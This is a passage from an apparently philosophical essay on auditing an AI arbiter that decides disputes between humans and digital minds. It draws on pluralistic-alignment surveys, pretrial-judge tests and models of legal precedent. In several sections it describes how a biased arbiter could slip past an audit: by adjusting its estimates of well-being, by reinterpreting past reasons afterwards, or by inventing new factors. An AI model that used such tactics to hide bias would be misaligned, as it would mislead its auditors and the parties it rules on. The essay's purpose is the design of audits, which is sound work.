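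This approach is strongest where a moral view depends on a factual claim. Some people would rule against every digital mind because they think only biological neurons can produce consciousness. Evidence bears on that claim, at least in principle, and an auditor could remove the view if the evidence turned decisively against the claim. According to Birch, an AI system could become a "sentience candidate", a being that policymakers should take precautions for, if it had the features that some leading scientific theories link to consciousness.

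Evidence does much less to sort moral views that agree on the facts. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) find hardly any examples in Birch's book of moral views that fall outside the zone. The main example is the view that we should maximize the suffering of all animals. Birch does include considerations about the sanctity of all human life, sentient or not, so some views that favour humans as such may well be inside. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also observe that Birch builds his principles on the one duty he thinks all reasonable views share, not to cause gratuitous suffering. Views that centre on autonomy, tradition or religious commandments then risk being sidelined even though they are officially in the zone.

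The scientific boundary is also unclear. Biopsychism is the view that all living organisms are conscious. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong read Birch as placing it outside the zone, while Lakhany reads him as admitting it. Lakhany argues that Birch faces a dilemma. If the zone includes biopsychism, precautions extend to plants and single cells, and the framework no longer guides anyone. If Birch counts only the kinds of evidence that biopsychists think irrelevant, he takes a side in the dispute. *Sentience and society*, a commentary on the book, adds that the framework overlooks the value judgements scientists make when they assess the evidence. An auditor who relies on a panel of experts should therefore expect its members' values to affect the list.

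### Surveys of what people believe

The auditor could also ask people which views are reasonable. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) borrow the term "Overton window" from political science, where it means the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. They call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. To find the window, they suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers, polling people on which groups are reasonable, and dropping answers with too little support.

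Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, carried out a version of this with about 1,200 people in the United States and 60 questions. For each of three questions, participants wrote a short answer and voted on at least ten answers from other participants. An algorithm then grouped participants by their votes rather than by the wording of their answers, and each group represented a viewpoint. A question about gun control produced six viewpoints. About 61% of participants held the largest one, and about 5% held a mixed position that supported both regulation and gun rights.

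Polling has the advantage that the auditor can publish the questions and the threshold, and other people can repeat the survey. But a small change in the threshold can matter a great deal. Under the joint test, a view that 5% of people hold can make a record pass just as well as one that 61% hold, provided that both are on the list. The mixed position on guns would stay on the list with a threshold of 4% but not with one of 6%.

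An AI model asked to draft the list may leave out some views, though using one would save money. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked participants how well the answers of eight models represented their views, and counted a viewpoint as covered if the people who held it gave an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. The models covered 35% to 41% of viewpoints on average, and the best answers from all eight together covered 69%. The models were answering ordinary questions, so asking them directly for a list of views might work better. Training can also help. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to cover more perspectives, which outperformed larger models that had only been prompted to do so.

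The omissions may also follow a pattern. *POW* (2025) found that most of the models it audited would not or could not argue for left- or right-wing authoritarian positions, or for positions combining right-wing economics with social liberalism. Some newer models argued for a wider range of positions. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer views when they are given information about the user's beliefs, so an auditor who mentions a personal opinion in the prompt may get a shorter list.

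Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, recommend measuring the coverage and validity of a draft list of views. Coverage is the share of the views people actually hold that appear in the list, and validity is the share of the listed views that people actually hold. If people hold eight views and the list contains six, four of which match, coverage is 50% and validity is 67%.

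Popularity is a poor guide to whether a moral view is reasonable, as many once-popular views about slavery show. A survey of humans about disputes between humans and digital minds also leaves out the digital minds' views.

### A list agreed in advance

Humans and digital minds could ratify the list of admissible views before any cases arise. Neither side could then complain that the auditor had imposed a foreign morality on it, and neither would know which cases each view would decide. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar case for settling the larger division of resources early, citing hedging against moral error, respect for moral pluralism, strategic considerations and political realism.

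But an agreement reflects the bargaining power of the parties. If humans hold all the power when the parties sign, they can refuse any list that omits the humans-first view. Two equally strong sides might not produce a better list, because each could accept the other's favourite view in exchange for including its own. The list would then contain both the humans-first view and the digital-minds-first view, so an arbiter that always favoured one side would pass the audit, whichever side it favoured.

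Many of the affected digital minds will also not exist yet when the parties sign. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether measures that look attractive beforehand would still be permissible when the time came to enforce them. They suggest checking whether we would accept the same measures for non-digital minds in similar circumstances. Few people would think that an agreement between two groups of adults binds a child born after it was made, at least if the adults signed away something important.

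### May being human count in itself?

The auditor's hardest decision is probably whether to admit views like "humans first". Many people think it is acceptable for humans to put other humans first, and a list without any such view would exclude theirs. But if the list includes "humans first", an arbiter that never rules for a digital mind can pass the audit.

The case against humans first starts with a principle that Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2014, that we should not discriminate between minds that differ only in what they run on. A companion principle, ontogeny non-discrimination, extends this to minds that differ only in how they came into existence. Suppose doctors make a perfect digital copy of the retired man's brain shortly before he dies. The copy has his memories, plans and feelings. Under humans first, the copy would lose a dispute that the man would have won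 the day before. Someone who thinks the copy is conscious will find it hard to justify the difference.

One can argue for human partiality and still accept that the copy has equal status. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Bernard Williams for the idea that a community or a species may favour its own members over outsiders who are just as deserving. Most states do this when they spend more on poor citizens than on poorer foreigners. A father who feeds his own children first need not think that other children matter less. The two non-discrimination principles are about moral status, so they allow the view that humans may favour other humans, provided it doesn't claim that silicon minds matter less.

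That defence works much better for a human than for an arbiter. Reasons of this kind depend on who is acting. A judge has to step aside when his own child's case comes to court, and an AI arbiter that could favour its own kind would presumably favour digital minds. Someone who wants the arbiter to put humans first therefore has to add that it acts on behalf of a human community, as a welfare office acts on behalf of a state. This is plausible for some arbiters, but much less so for one that both sides are supposed to trust.

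Shelly Kagan's theory of moral status, as Shulman and Bostrom describe it, gives the same interest more weight in a being with higher status, where status depends on psychological capacities and potentials. Humans would then have stronger claims than digital minds with much simpler psychologies. But the theory gives no weight to being human as such, and digital minds with superhuman capacities could have a higher status than ours. An auditor can admit the theory without violating either non-discrimination principle.

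The admissible views can also include limited partiality toward humans. One such kind of view multiplies the human's gain by a number p and awards the resource to the human if the result is larger than the digital mind's gain. With p = 1 this is W. In the six-case example, the human also wins case 5 once p is above 1.25, case 3 once it is above 2 and case 1 once it is above 5. The arbiter that always rules for the human is therefore consistent with this kind of view only if a human's gain counts for more than five times as much as an equal gain to a digital mind. An auditor who caps p at 2 admits some partiality toward humans, and that arbiter still fails.

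Capping how much a view may favour humans seems better than banning such partiality or leaving it unlimited, because people who disagree about whether to favour humans can still argue about how much. It is unclear what the cap should be. It also seems fair to let views multiply digital minds' gains, up to the same cap.

### Protecting humans without ranking substrates

Some views protect humans from super-beneficiaries without counting humanity as a reason in itself. Ordinary prioritarianism gives humans little protection, even in a version that takes the square root of each individual's well-being before adding up the results. If ten digital minds with 100 units of well-being each replace one human with 1 unit, the total still rises from 1 to 100.

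Group prioritarianism applies the same idea to whole groups. It adds up the well-being of all humans and of all digital minds separately, and then applies a concave function g, one that flattens out as its input grows, to each total:

value = g(total human well-being) + g(total digital well-being)

Further gains for the better-off group then count for less. Suppose that digital minds turn resources into well-being 1,000 times as efficiently as humans do. If g is the square root and humans get a share x of all resources, with the rest going to digital minds, the best division maximizes √x + √(1000(1 − x)). This gives digital minds 1,000 times as much as humans, who get about 0.1%. If digital minds are 10,000 times as efficient, humans get about 0.01%, the same share as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. If g is the logarithm, each group gets half, however efficient digital minds are.

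The view treats the two groups symmetrically, favouring whichever has less well-being, but it can produce very one-sided rulings. Suppose that digital minds as a group have 100 times as much well-being as humans. With the square root, a small gain for a human then counts ten times as much as an equal gain for a digital mind. No digital mind in the six cases gains more than five times as much as the human, so the human wins all six. If humans had 100 times as much well-being instead, the digital mind would win all six.

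An auditor who admits group prioritarianism has to establish each group's total well-being as well as the facts of each dispute. Otherwise an arbiter could explain any long run of rulings for one side by claiming that the other side was much better off overall. The view's verdicts also depend on how the auditor draws the groups. If every individual is a separate group, the view becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, it favours whichever side adds more to total well-being. It may also favour a rich member of a poor group over a poor member of a rich one, which is an unattractive consequence.

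### Too wide, too narrow or lopsided

A list of views is too wide if nearly any record passes. The number of views matters less than their content. With 20 cases, 1,000 views that each allow one record can pass at most 1,000 of the 1,048,576 possible records, or about 0.1%. Problems come from views flexible enough to fit almost anything, and from single views that match the behaviour the auditor is looking for. For example, a list of four views that includes "Humans first" is too wide for an auditor who wants to catch favouritism towards humans.

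A list is too narrow if an arbiter can pass only by agreeing with the auditor's own verdicts. In the extreme case, the list contains only W, and the joint test checks only whether the arbiter's verdicts maximize well-being. A longer list can have the same fault, even if the auditor calls it pluralistic. For example, W, the prioritarian family and group prioritarianism all base their verdicts only on well-being, so an arbiter that consistently upheld contracts would probably fail against every one of them.

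A lopsided list leans towards one side. To measure this, the auditor can apply every view to the same cases and count how often the human wins:

| View | Human wins in cases 1, 3 and 5 | Human wins in all six cases |
|---|---|---|
| W (welfare) | 0 of 3 | 3 of 6 |
| N (need) | 2 of 3 | 3 of 6 |
| E (entitlement) | 2 of 3 | 3 of 6 |
| Limited partiality, p = 1.5 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 6 |
| Group prioritarianism, digital group 100 times better off | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 |
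| Humans first | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 |
| Digital minds first | 0 of 3 | 0 of 6 |

The choice of cases strongly affects which way a view appears to lean. Judged by cases 1, 3 and 5 alone, W looks hostile to humans, but only because the digital mind happens to gain more in all three. W favours the human in cases 2, 4 and 6, which are their mirror images. Counting over complete mirror pairs removes this effect, so any remaining lean comes from something the swap leaves unchanged. For humans first, that is the preference for humans. For group prioritarianism, it is the gap between the two groups' totals, which stays the same when two individuals change places. Whether mirror cases should also swap the group totals depends on which differences between cases count as relevant.

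The auditor then has to combine these counts into one figure for the whole list, but an average can mislead. When the list contains W, N, E and the humans-first view, the human wins 15 of 24 verdicts, or 62.5%. Adding the digital-minds-first view brings the average back to 50%, but makes the list worse at catching favouritism, because an arbiter that always rules for digital minds can also pass. Averages are easy to manipulate too. Wu and Bodhwani note that when all perspectives have equal weight, splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. Someone could make a list look more balanced by entering W under three names.

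That trick does not affect the joint test, because a duplicate column never lets a new record pass. The test depends on the most extreme view in each direction, since a biased arbiter needs only one view that fits its rulings. The auditor should therefore report the range as well as the average. For W, N and E the range is 3–3. Adding limited partiality with p = 1.5 widens it to 3–4, and adding the humans-first view widens it to 3–6.

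The result would be much more informative if auditors also published how it changes with which moral views are admitted, for example "passes only if the 'humans first' view is admitted" instead of just "passes".

### Should digital minds have a say?

If people may object to rules that others impose on them, it seems wrong to leave out the digital minds whose claims the arbiter will decide. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted by Lister, objects to theories that require only reasonable people's consent, because unreasonable people are just as likely to be affected by what the authorities do and their lives matter too. A digital mind could make the same objection to a list of admissible views that only humans had written. Rawls's standard has no obvious place for digital minds, since he wrote of citizens and of "common human reason".

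Giving digital minds a vote on the list of admitted views assumes that they have moral claims, which is partly what the list is about. Refusing them a vote also assumes an answer, that they have no claims or at least weaker ones. People who reject AI consciousness entirely would see a vote for digital minds as a second vote for software companies.

A survey threshold for admitting moral views becomes meaningless if a view's supporters can make a million copies of themselves overnight. A survey could make copies share a single vote, but a developer could still create digital minds that sincerely support whatever list of admissible views the developer prefers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that parents routinely pass on their values by teaching, but that instilling specific dispositions by genetic engineering would be more controversial. They leave open whether building minds to accept human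 privileges would be objectionable in the same way.

Digital minds could instead have the right to nominate views but not to vote. Anyone, human or digital, could propose a view, and the auditor would apply the same published criteria to every proposal. Copying would then bring no advantage, because a million nominations of the same view add only one column to the grid. No one would have to settle whether a nominator was conscious, because the merit of a view doesn't depend on that. A developer could still train its digital minds to nominate a view that fits its own arbiter's rulings, so nominations should close before the arbiter hears its first case.

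## What may count as a relevant difference between two cases

Two rulings conflict only if no relevant difference between the cases explains them. Taken together, the arbiter's rulings for the retired man and then for the surgical patient fit neither the entitlement view nor the benefit view, but its developer could still defend it in two ways.

One way to defend both rulings is to point to a difference between the cases. The man's case was about electricity and the patient's was about computing time. If disputes over electricity should be decided by contract and disputes over computing time by benefit, both rulings are correct. The other way is to attribute a different factual estimate to the arbiter. If it estimated that the ten digital minds would gain almost nothing from a year of life, perhaps because it doubted that they were conscious, the benefit view supports both rulings.

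Any two cases differ in some way, and nobody can measure a digital mind's well-being directly, so a developer can nearly always use one of these defences. The auditor therefore has to decide beforehand which features of a case a moral view may take into account and who establishes the facts. Economists have faced both problems when testing human judges.

### Testing judges without knowing their values

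*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) tests whether judges in New York City make systematic mistakes when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Under the city's system, judges are supposed to consider only the risk that a released defendant will fail to appear in court.

A judge who predicts accurately may still make decisions that look strange, because the judge may care about something the researcher ignores, such as the defendant's age, or may have noticed something in the courtroom that nobody recorded. In Rambachan's test, a judge therefore fails only if the decisions can't be explained by accurate predictions combined with any values from a broad class and any private information the judge could have had. This is the joint test with a class of utility functions as the admissible set, though Rambachan is looking for errors of prediction,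 while the auditor of an arbiter is looking for changes of moral view.

In the simplest version, two numbers describe a judge's values. Let a be the harm of releasing someone who then fails to appear, and b the harm of detaining someone who would have appeared, scaled so that a + b = 1. If a defendant would fail to appear with probability q, the expected harm is aq for releasing and b(1 − q) for detaining. Releasing has the lower expected harm when q is below b, so b is the judge's threshold.

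Some recorded characteristics, such as race, may change the threshold. A judge with a different threshold for Black defendants would be discriminating, but could still be following consistent values. All other characteristics may affect only the judge's estimate of q, an assumption Rambachan calls an exclusion restriction.

Now take defendants who share all the characteristics that may change the threshold. If the judge predicts accurately, no group of released defendants can have a failure rate above b, because everyone in it had a risk of b or less as far as the judge could tell. Likewise, no group of detained defendants can have a failure rate below b. Rambachan proves that the judge passes exactly when

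highest μ₁ ≤ lowest μ̄₀

Here μ₁ is the failure rate among a group's released defendants, and μ̄₀ is the highest failure rate its detained defendants could have had. The comparison covers all groups that share a threshold.

Some invented figures show how a judge can fail:

| Group | Failure rate of released defendants | Highest possible failure rate of detained defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Has missed court dates before | 40% | 60% |
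| Has never missed a court date | 15% | 30% |

The releases in the first group require a threshold of at least 40%, and the detentions in the second require one of at most 30%, so no single threshold is consistent with both. The judge released people who were riskier than some of those detained, which Rambachan calls a misranking.

### When every decision fits

If a record of missed court dates may change the threshold, the judge could use a threshold of 50% for the first group and 20% for the second. Being more lenient towards people who have missed court before is odd, but the figures no longer conflict.

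The conflict also disappears if we allow any assumption about the detained defendants' failure rate. Nobody can observe whether they would have appeared in court, so perhaps everyone the judge detained in the second group would have failed to appear, and the judge had some way of knowing this.

Rambachan proves that both problems are general. If every characteristic may affect the threshold, all of a judge's decisions fit some set of values, as long as each group's detained defendants could have been at least as risky as its released ones. If there is no limit on the missing data, all decisions fit even when the researcher excludes some characteristics. A working test must therefore exclude some characteristics and limit what the missing data could be.

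A researcher needs to justify an exclusion, and Rambachan suggests three ways to do so. The researcher can follow established practice in the field, appeal to legal or social norms about what should not affect a decision, or repeat the test under several exclusions and report how the result changes. An arbiter's auditor could use all three. Under established moral theories, features such as welfare, need and prior ownership are relevant. Norms of fairness are grounds for excluding others, such as which company built a digital mind. Where people disagree about whether a feature may count, as they do about being human in itself, the auditor can run the test with and without it.

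Excluding a feature achieves little if the arbiter can use a substitute. For example, a view that favours "parties that need food" still favours humans. The auditor can reduce this problem by asking why a feature matters and then describing it in terms that could apply to either side. Suppose the developer says that electricity is special because people can freeze without it. The relevant feature is then the risk of death. In the retired man's case, the ten digital minds needed the electricity to stay alive, so the developer's explanation supports them, even though they lost.

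The choice of features also affects mirror pairs. Group prioritarianism depends on the two groups' totals, so a full mirror image must swap those totals as well as the two parties. When digital minds are 100 times better off as a group, the human wins case 1 despite the smaller gain. In the full mirror image, humans are the better-off group, and the digital mind wins with a gain of 2 against 10. Each side wins once, as in the mirror pairs for W, N and E. If the auditor excludes group totals, they should make no difference to any ruling.

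### The results from New York

The data cover arrests in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. After exclusions, the main sample has about 569,000 cases and 265 judges. Rambachan tested the 25 judges who heard the most cases. Each heard at least 5,000, and together they heard 243,118.

To put limits on the missing data, Rambachan relied on the near-random assignment of judges to cases within each courtroom and shift. Lenient and strict judges therefore see similar defendants, and the lenient ones reveal more about how those defendants behave because they release more of them. Suppose lenient judges release 90% of a group, and 18% of the whole group are released and fail to appear. If the remaining 10% would all have failed to appear too, the failure rate for the whole group would be 28%, so that is the maximum. Suppose a stricter judge releases only 60% of similar defendants,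 and 9% of the group are released and fail to appear. The 40% in detention can then account for at most 28 − 9 = 19 percentage points of failures, so their failure rate is at most 19/40, or 47.5%.

Most combinations of characteristics were too rare to compare. Coding the recorded facts as yes-or-no answers produced 134,062 combinations, with an average of about four cases each. Rambachan therefore trained a statistical model on defendants whom other judges had released and used it to sort defendants into ten groups by predicted risk. He then tested for misrankings between released defendants in the riskier half and detained defendants in the safer half.

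| Characteristics that may affect the judge's values | Judges who fail, before correction | Judges who fail, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

The correction accounts for testing many judges at once. With 25 tests at the 5% level, one or two judges could fail by chance even if all of them predicted accurately. After the correction, the chance of even one false failure is about 5%. From the lowest figure in the last column, five judges out of 25, Rambachan concludes that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. These 25 are the busiest judges and may not be typical of the other 240.

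More judges failed the test when the felony charge could affect their values, even though allowing more characteristics to affect those values should make the test easier to pass. This is probably because Rambachan rebuilt the risk groups for each version, so the four rows do not compare exactly the same groups of defendants.

Rambachan (2024), the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* under the same title, also reports at least 20%, though its abstract refers to "misconduct risk" instead of the risk of failing to appear. The share of judges who fail can depend heavily on the choice of outcome. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, found the same rates as in the table when the outcome was failure to appear. When they counted either failure to appear or a new arrest as misconduct, at least 64% of judges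 failed. When they treated failure to appear, non-violent crime and violent crime as separate outcomes, at least 20% did.

Rambachan and Ludwig stress that a failed test suggests that the judge predicts inaccurately, that the excluded characteristics affect the judge's values, or both. In their example, if family circumstances missing from the data made defendants more likely to miss court and judges more reluctant to detain them, a judge could fail the test without making any mistake. Similarly, an arbiter may fail an audit because it changed its moral view or because it consistently followed a feature that the auditor was wrong to exclude.

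The study can also help an auditor decide which cases to collect. For every judge who failed before the correction, the largest misranking involved defendants in the two safest or two riskiest groups. When the researchers tested only the middle six groups, every judge passed. An audit of only close disputes might likewise miss inconsistencies that appear when one side has a much stronger claim.

### Who establishes the facts

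An arbiter's estimates of digital well-being create the same kind of loophole as the unknown behaviour of detained defendants, but a wider one. Judges release some defendants, so researchers can see how people similar to the detained ones behave. Nobody has yet observed any digital mind's well-being on a scale that humans share, so comparing lenient and strict arbiters can't limit the estimates.

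The six-case example shows how much this matters. Suppose the admissible set contains only W, on which the side that gains more should win. The human gains are certain, but the arbiter has some freedom in estimating the digital gains:

| Freedom in estimating digital gains | Records that W can support, out of 64 | Can an arbiter that always rules for the human pass? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | No |
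| One adjustment of up to 40% either way, the same in every case | 3 | No |
| A separate adjustment of up to 40% in each case | 4 | No |
| One adjustment of any size, the same in every case | 7 | Yes |
| A separate adjustment of any size in each case | 64 | Yes |

If an arbiter can adjust gains freely in each case, it can't fail the joint test, even though the list contains only one view and that view has no adjustable weights. Requiring the same adjustment in every case removes most of this freedom, but the most one-sided records still pass. If the arbiter multiplies all digital gains by 0.1, the human wins all six cases. This has the same effect as multiplying human gains by ten, so a cap on partiality towards humans doesn't constrain an arbiter that can discount digital gains instead.

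Limiting the size of the adjustment is much more effective. With a margin of 40%, the digital mind in case 1 still gains at least 6 against the human's 2, and no permitted estimate makes W support a ruling for the human.

The simplest solution is for the auditor to write test cases that state each side's gain and require the arbiter to rule on those figures. This works well for invented disputes, but in real ones the gains aren't given. For these, the auditor could publish a range for the gains of each kind of digital mind and accept any estimate within it. The arbiter should then use a single probability of consciousness for each kind of mind. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain model is conscious, it should use 30% whether the model is asking for electricity or for computing time, unless new evidence comes in.

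A third option is to have someone else establish the facts. Rambachan did something similar by predicting each defendant's risk from the decisions of judges outside the group of 25 under test. An independent assessor could estimate both sides' gains before the arbiter rules. The assessor may be wrong, or biased against digital minds, but can't tailor the estimates to rulings that haven't been made. The auditor would then conclude that the arbiter was consistent given the assessor's findings.

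An arbiter could still use what it learns at a hearing. Under Rambachan's test, judges may use any private information, as long as their predictions are right on average for defendants with the same recorded characteristics. An auditor could adopt the same rule. An arbiter could then find that one digital mind would gain less than is typical for its kind, but it couldn't find this about nearly every mind of that kind.

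Some facts need less protection because an auditor can check them independently. A public register can show who held a contract, and a meter can show how much electricity a digital mind uses. An auditor with little money should spend it on the estimates of well-being, which the arbiter can adjust most freely.

### What courts do with new differences

Even when the facts are settled, an arbiter may point to a feature that no earlier case had, as courts often do. Under the common law doctrine of precedent, a later court has to follow an earlier decision or distinguish it by identifying a difference that justifies another outcome. The philosopher John Horty (2025) examines how past decisions can constrain later courts and still leave them free to deal with new situations. His answer is the reason model of precedent, which draws on work by Grant Lamond.

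Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, sets the model out in these steps:

- A factor is a relevant fact that favours one side.
- A reason is a set of factors that all favour the same side.
- A case consists of all the factors present, the winning side, and the reason that the court gave for its decision.
- Each case implies a priority ordering. The court's reason, and any larger set of factors that contains it, outranks every set of factors that the losing side had in that case.
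- A case base is a collection of decided cases. It is inconsistent if, for some pair of reasons U and V, one case implies that U outranks V and another implies that V outranks U.
- A court may decide a new case on a given reason only if adding the decision keeps the case base consistent.

Suppose an arbiter has decided a dispute over a resource. The human claimant would suffer an irreversible loss without it (h1), but more digital minds than humans would benefit from it (d1). The arbiter ruled for the human and gave h1 as its reason, so h1 outranks d1.

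A second dispute has both of these factors and a new one, that the digital party faces deletion (d2). The arbiter has several options:

| Ruling in the second dispute | What it implies | Consistent with the first ruling? |
|---|---|---|
| Human wins because of h1 | h1 outranks d1, d2, and the two together | Yes |
| Digital side wins because of d2 | d2 outranks h1 | Yes |
| Digital side wins because of d1 | d1 outranks h1 | No |

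The arbiter can consistently rule for the digital side because of the threatened deletion, since nobody faced deletion in the first dispute. Ruling the same way because more digital minds would benefit would be inconsistent, since the arbiter has already treated that as less important than the human's irreversible loss. Whether the ruling is consistent therefore depends on the reason given for it.

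Distinguishing a case in this way constrains later rulings. If the arbiter rules for the digital side because of d2, it commits itself to the priority of d2 over h1, so it must rule for the digital side in a third dispute with only h1 and d2. If it had given d1 and d2 together as its reason, it could still rule either way in the third dispute, because a reason with more factors applies to fewer cases.

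The reason model is attractive for an audit because it doesn't need a list of admissible views. The auditor only has to settle the factors and which side each one favours, and can then infer the priorities among them from the arbiter's rulings. But if the arbiter may keep inventing factors, it can distinguish every new case from earlier ones, and a commitment about a factor that never comes up again doesn't constrain its later rulings. The auditor should therefore publish a fairly short list of factors in advance.

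A more serious weakness of the reason model is that it assigns every factor to one side. Suppose the arbiter lets a human's irreversible loss outweigh a larger number of digital beneficiaries, then lets a larger number of human beneficiaries outweigh a digital mind's irreversible loss. It has treated irreversible loss as decisive only when the human suffers it. The reason model finds no inconsistency, because the two cases have no factors in common. The auditor can fix this by describing each factor without mentioning the kind of party, for example "would suffer an irreversible loss", and letting it count for whichever side has it. The first ruling then implies that irreversible loss outranks numbers, which the second ruling contradicts.

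The model can also miss longer circles. Let h2 be the factor that the human has a contract for the resource, and suppose four disputes with one factor on each side end as follows: h1 beats d1, d2 beats h1, h2 beats d2, and d1 beats h2. No two rulings contradict each other directly, so the case base is consistent under the model. But no set of fixed weights for the four factors could produce these rulings, since d1 would have to weigh less than itself. This arbiter would fail the joint test if every view on the auditor's list gave each factor a fixed weight.

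### Changing the reason afterwards

A court can avoid following a precedent by finding something new in the present case. Mullins discusses another way, in which the court points to a fact from the old case that is missing now and treats it as part of the original reason.

In an example from Mullins, a court decided that an airline's ban on a passenger's dog was discriminatory because the dog was an assistance animal. The dog was also on a leash, but the court didn't rely on this. A later court has a case about an assistance dog that is off the leash. To avoid following the precedent, it reinterprets the earlier decision as applying only to assistance animals on a leash. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation. The House of Lords once used it to narrow a doctrine that protected employers from paying for injuries their workers caused to one another. It confined earlier decisions to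 workers engaged in the same activity.

An arbiter could also change its stated reason after the fact. Suppose that a human with an irreversible loss (h1) and a contract (h2) won against a larger number of digital beneficiaries (d1), and that the arbiter gave only h1 as its reason. If a new dispute has h1 and d1 but no contract, the arbiter has to rule for the human. But if it is allowed to say that its earlier reason was h1 and h2 together, it can rule for the digital side because of d1.

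Mullins proves that if courts narrow every past decision as far as possible, the reason model imposes exactly the same requirements as a weaker account, the result model. The result model ignores the reasons courts give, so under unlimited reinterpretation stated reasons lose their binding force. Under this model, a past decision binds a later court only if the new case is at least as strong for the earlier winner, meaning that it has every factor that favoured the winner before and no new factor for the other side. In the example, the new human has no contract, so her case is weaker and the old ruling doesn't bind the arbiter.

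Mullins still defends the reason model, with qualifications. Reinterpretation can't change who won a past case or add a fact that the case didn't contain. It removes something from the priority ordering, whereas distinguishing adds to it. Mullins therefore treats reinterpretation as a constrained form of overruling, and thinks there are good reasons to allow it only in courts that have the power to overrule.

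He also considers a rule for related cases, which he defines for illustration as cases with the same stated reason and at least one shared factor on the losing side. A court that narrows the reason in one of them would have to narrow it in the same way in all of them. Suppose the arbiter has also ruled, again because of h1 and against d1, for a second human who had applied first but had no contract. It can't add the contract to its reason in both cases, because the second human didn't have one. A reason therefore becomes harder to narrow as the arbiter relies on it in more varied cases.

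Mullins prefers to treat this rule as a matter of coherence rather than a strict legal requirement, because a strict rule would make a court's reasons binding beyond the facts of its case. An auditor has less reason for this restraint, since an audit is meant to check whether the arbiter keeps to its own reasons. The easiest policy is to record each reason when the arbiter issues the ruling and to forbid later changes. This makes the test stricter, but the test is informative only if the arbiter's stated reasons match how it actually decides.

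The absence of a factor can sometimes reasonably count for the other side, as with the dog that is off the leash. But in Mullins's example of a trade secrets dispute, not having bribed the other company's employee doesn't count in the defendant's favour, although bribing one counts against the defendant. If "the human's loss is reversible" is a factor in favour of digital minds, the arbiter can also present many reinterpretations as ordinary distinguishing. Missing information is another problem, because a digital mind may have a backup copy that the case file doesn't mention. The auditor's list should therefore state which absences count as factors.

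### When the record is already inconsistent

Under the original reason model, a new decision must leave the case base consistent. If two past rulings already conflict, no decision can meet this requirement. In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, Canavotto studies a modified rule, suggested by Horty, that a new decision must not add new inconsistency. She proves that under this rule a court always has at least one permitted decision, even when the case base is inconsistent.

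Her main example also applies to an arbiter. In one past case with h1, h2 and d1, the arbiter ruled for the human because of h1. In another with h1, d1 and d2, it ruled for the digital side because of d1. The two rulings conflict over whether h1 outranks d1. In a new dispute with all four factors, the arbiter may not rule for the digital side because of d1 alone, since that would imply that d1 outranks h1 and h2 together. The first case implies the opposite, and the second didn't involve h2, so the conflict would be new. The arbiter may rule for the digital side because of d1 and d2, since it has never ruled against that combination.

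Canavotto's rule is useful for an auditor who monitors an arbiter over time, because the auditor can still check each new ruling after earlier rulings have conflicted. Under the joint test, an arbiter that fails once keeps failing as long as the conflicting rulings stay in the record, so a plain pass or fail gives it no incentive to be consistent afterwards.

The check is also fast. Canavotto proves that comparing the new ruling with the past ones is enough. If each side has won 100 cases, this takes at most 300 comparisons. Comparing every possible pair of opposing reasons would take over a million with ten factors on each side, and the number doubles with each additional factor.

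## Whether an arbiter must follow one view across cases

The joint test treats view-switching, or deciding different cases by different moral views, as a fault. Few people would fault a private person for this. Someone might give to a hospital in March because that saves the most lives, and to her old school in June out of loyalty. She has acted on two moral views without wronging anyone. If an arbiter may also switch views, an auditor should use the case-by-case test instead.

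### Integrity and checkerboard laws

In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a state should have integrity, a virtue he thought distinct from justice. Waldron (2019), in *The Rise and Decline of Integrity*, reports Dworkin's definition of integrity as the state following "a single, coherent set of principles" even if people disagree about justice. Marmor (2004), in *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?*, takes this to mean that a single rational moral agent could justify all the laws together. This is the joint test applied to laws instead of rulings, but without the restriction to admissible views.

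Dworkin's main example is the "checkerboard" law. Suppose the public is evenly split on abortion, and the legislature forbids it only to women born in odd-numbered years. *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism* (Westmoreland, 1991) explains that Dworkin saw no grounds in fairness or justice for condemning this law. It is fair because it gives each half of the public a roughly equal share of control, and each side thinks it leads to fewer injustices than a complete victory for the other side would. Most people would still reject it, which Dworkin explains by arguing that the state has to rely on a principle to defend one half of the law and deny the same principle to defend the other.

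An arbiter could use the benefit view for claims filed on odd dates and the entitlement view for claims filed on even dates. An admissible view would support each ruling, but some parties would lose only because of the date they filed.

Marmor and Westmoreland doubt that we need integrity to explain what is wrong with checkerboard laws. Marmor thinks the checkerboard abortion law is bad simply because there is no good reason to treat women differently according to their birthdays. Arbitrary lines are acceptable when there is a good reason to draw a line somewhere, as with the birth date cutoff for voting. Westmoreland argues that justice already condemns the abortion law, unless justice just means minimizing the number of injustices, which would sometimes require a state to convict innocent people.

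An auditor doesn't need to settle this dispute, since all three writers agree that the abortion law is wrong. But Westmoreland adds that if a state really did aim to minimize the number of injustices, the checkerboard law would have integrity, because one principle would support both halves. This matters for the audit because some theories of moral uncertainty likewise tell an arbiter to alternate between views. An arbiter that followed such a theory would pass the joint test if the auditor had admitted that theory.

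### Elga's two bets

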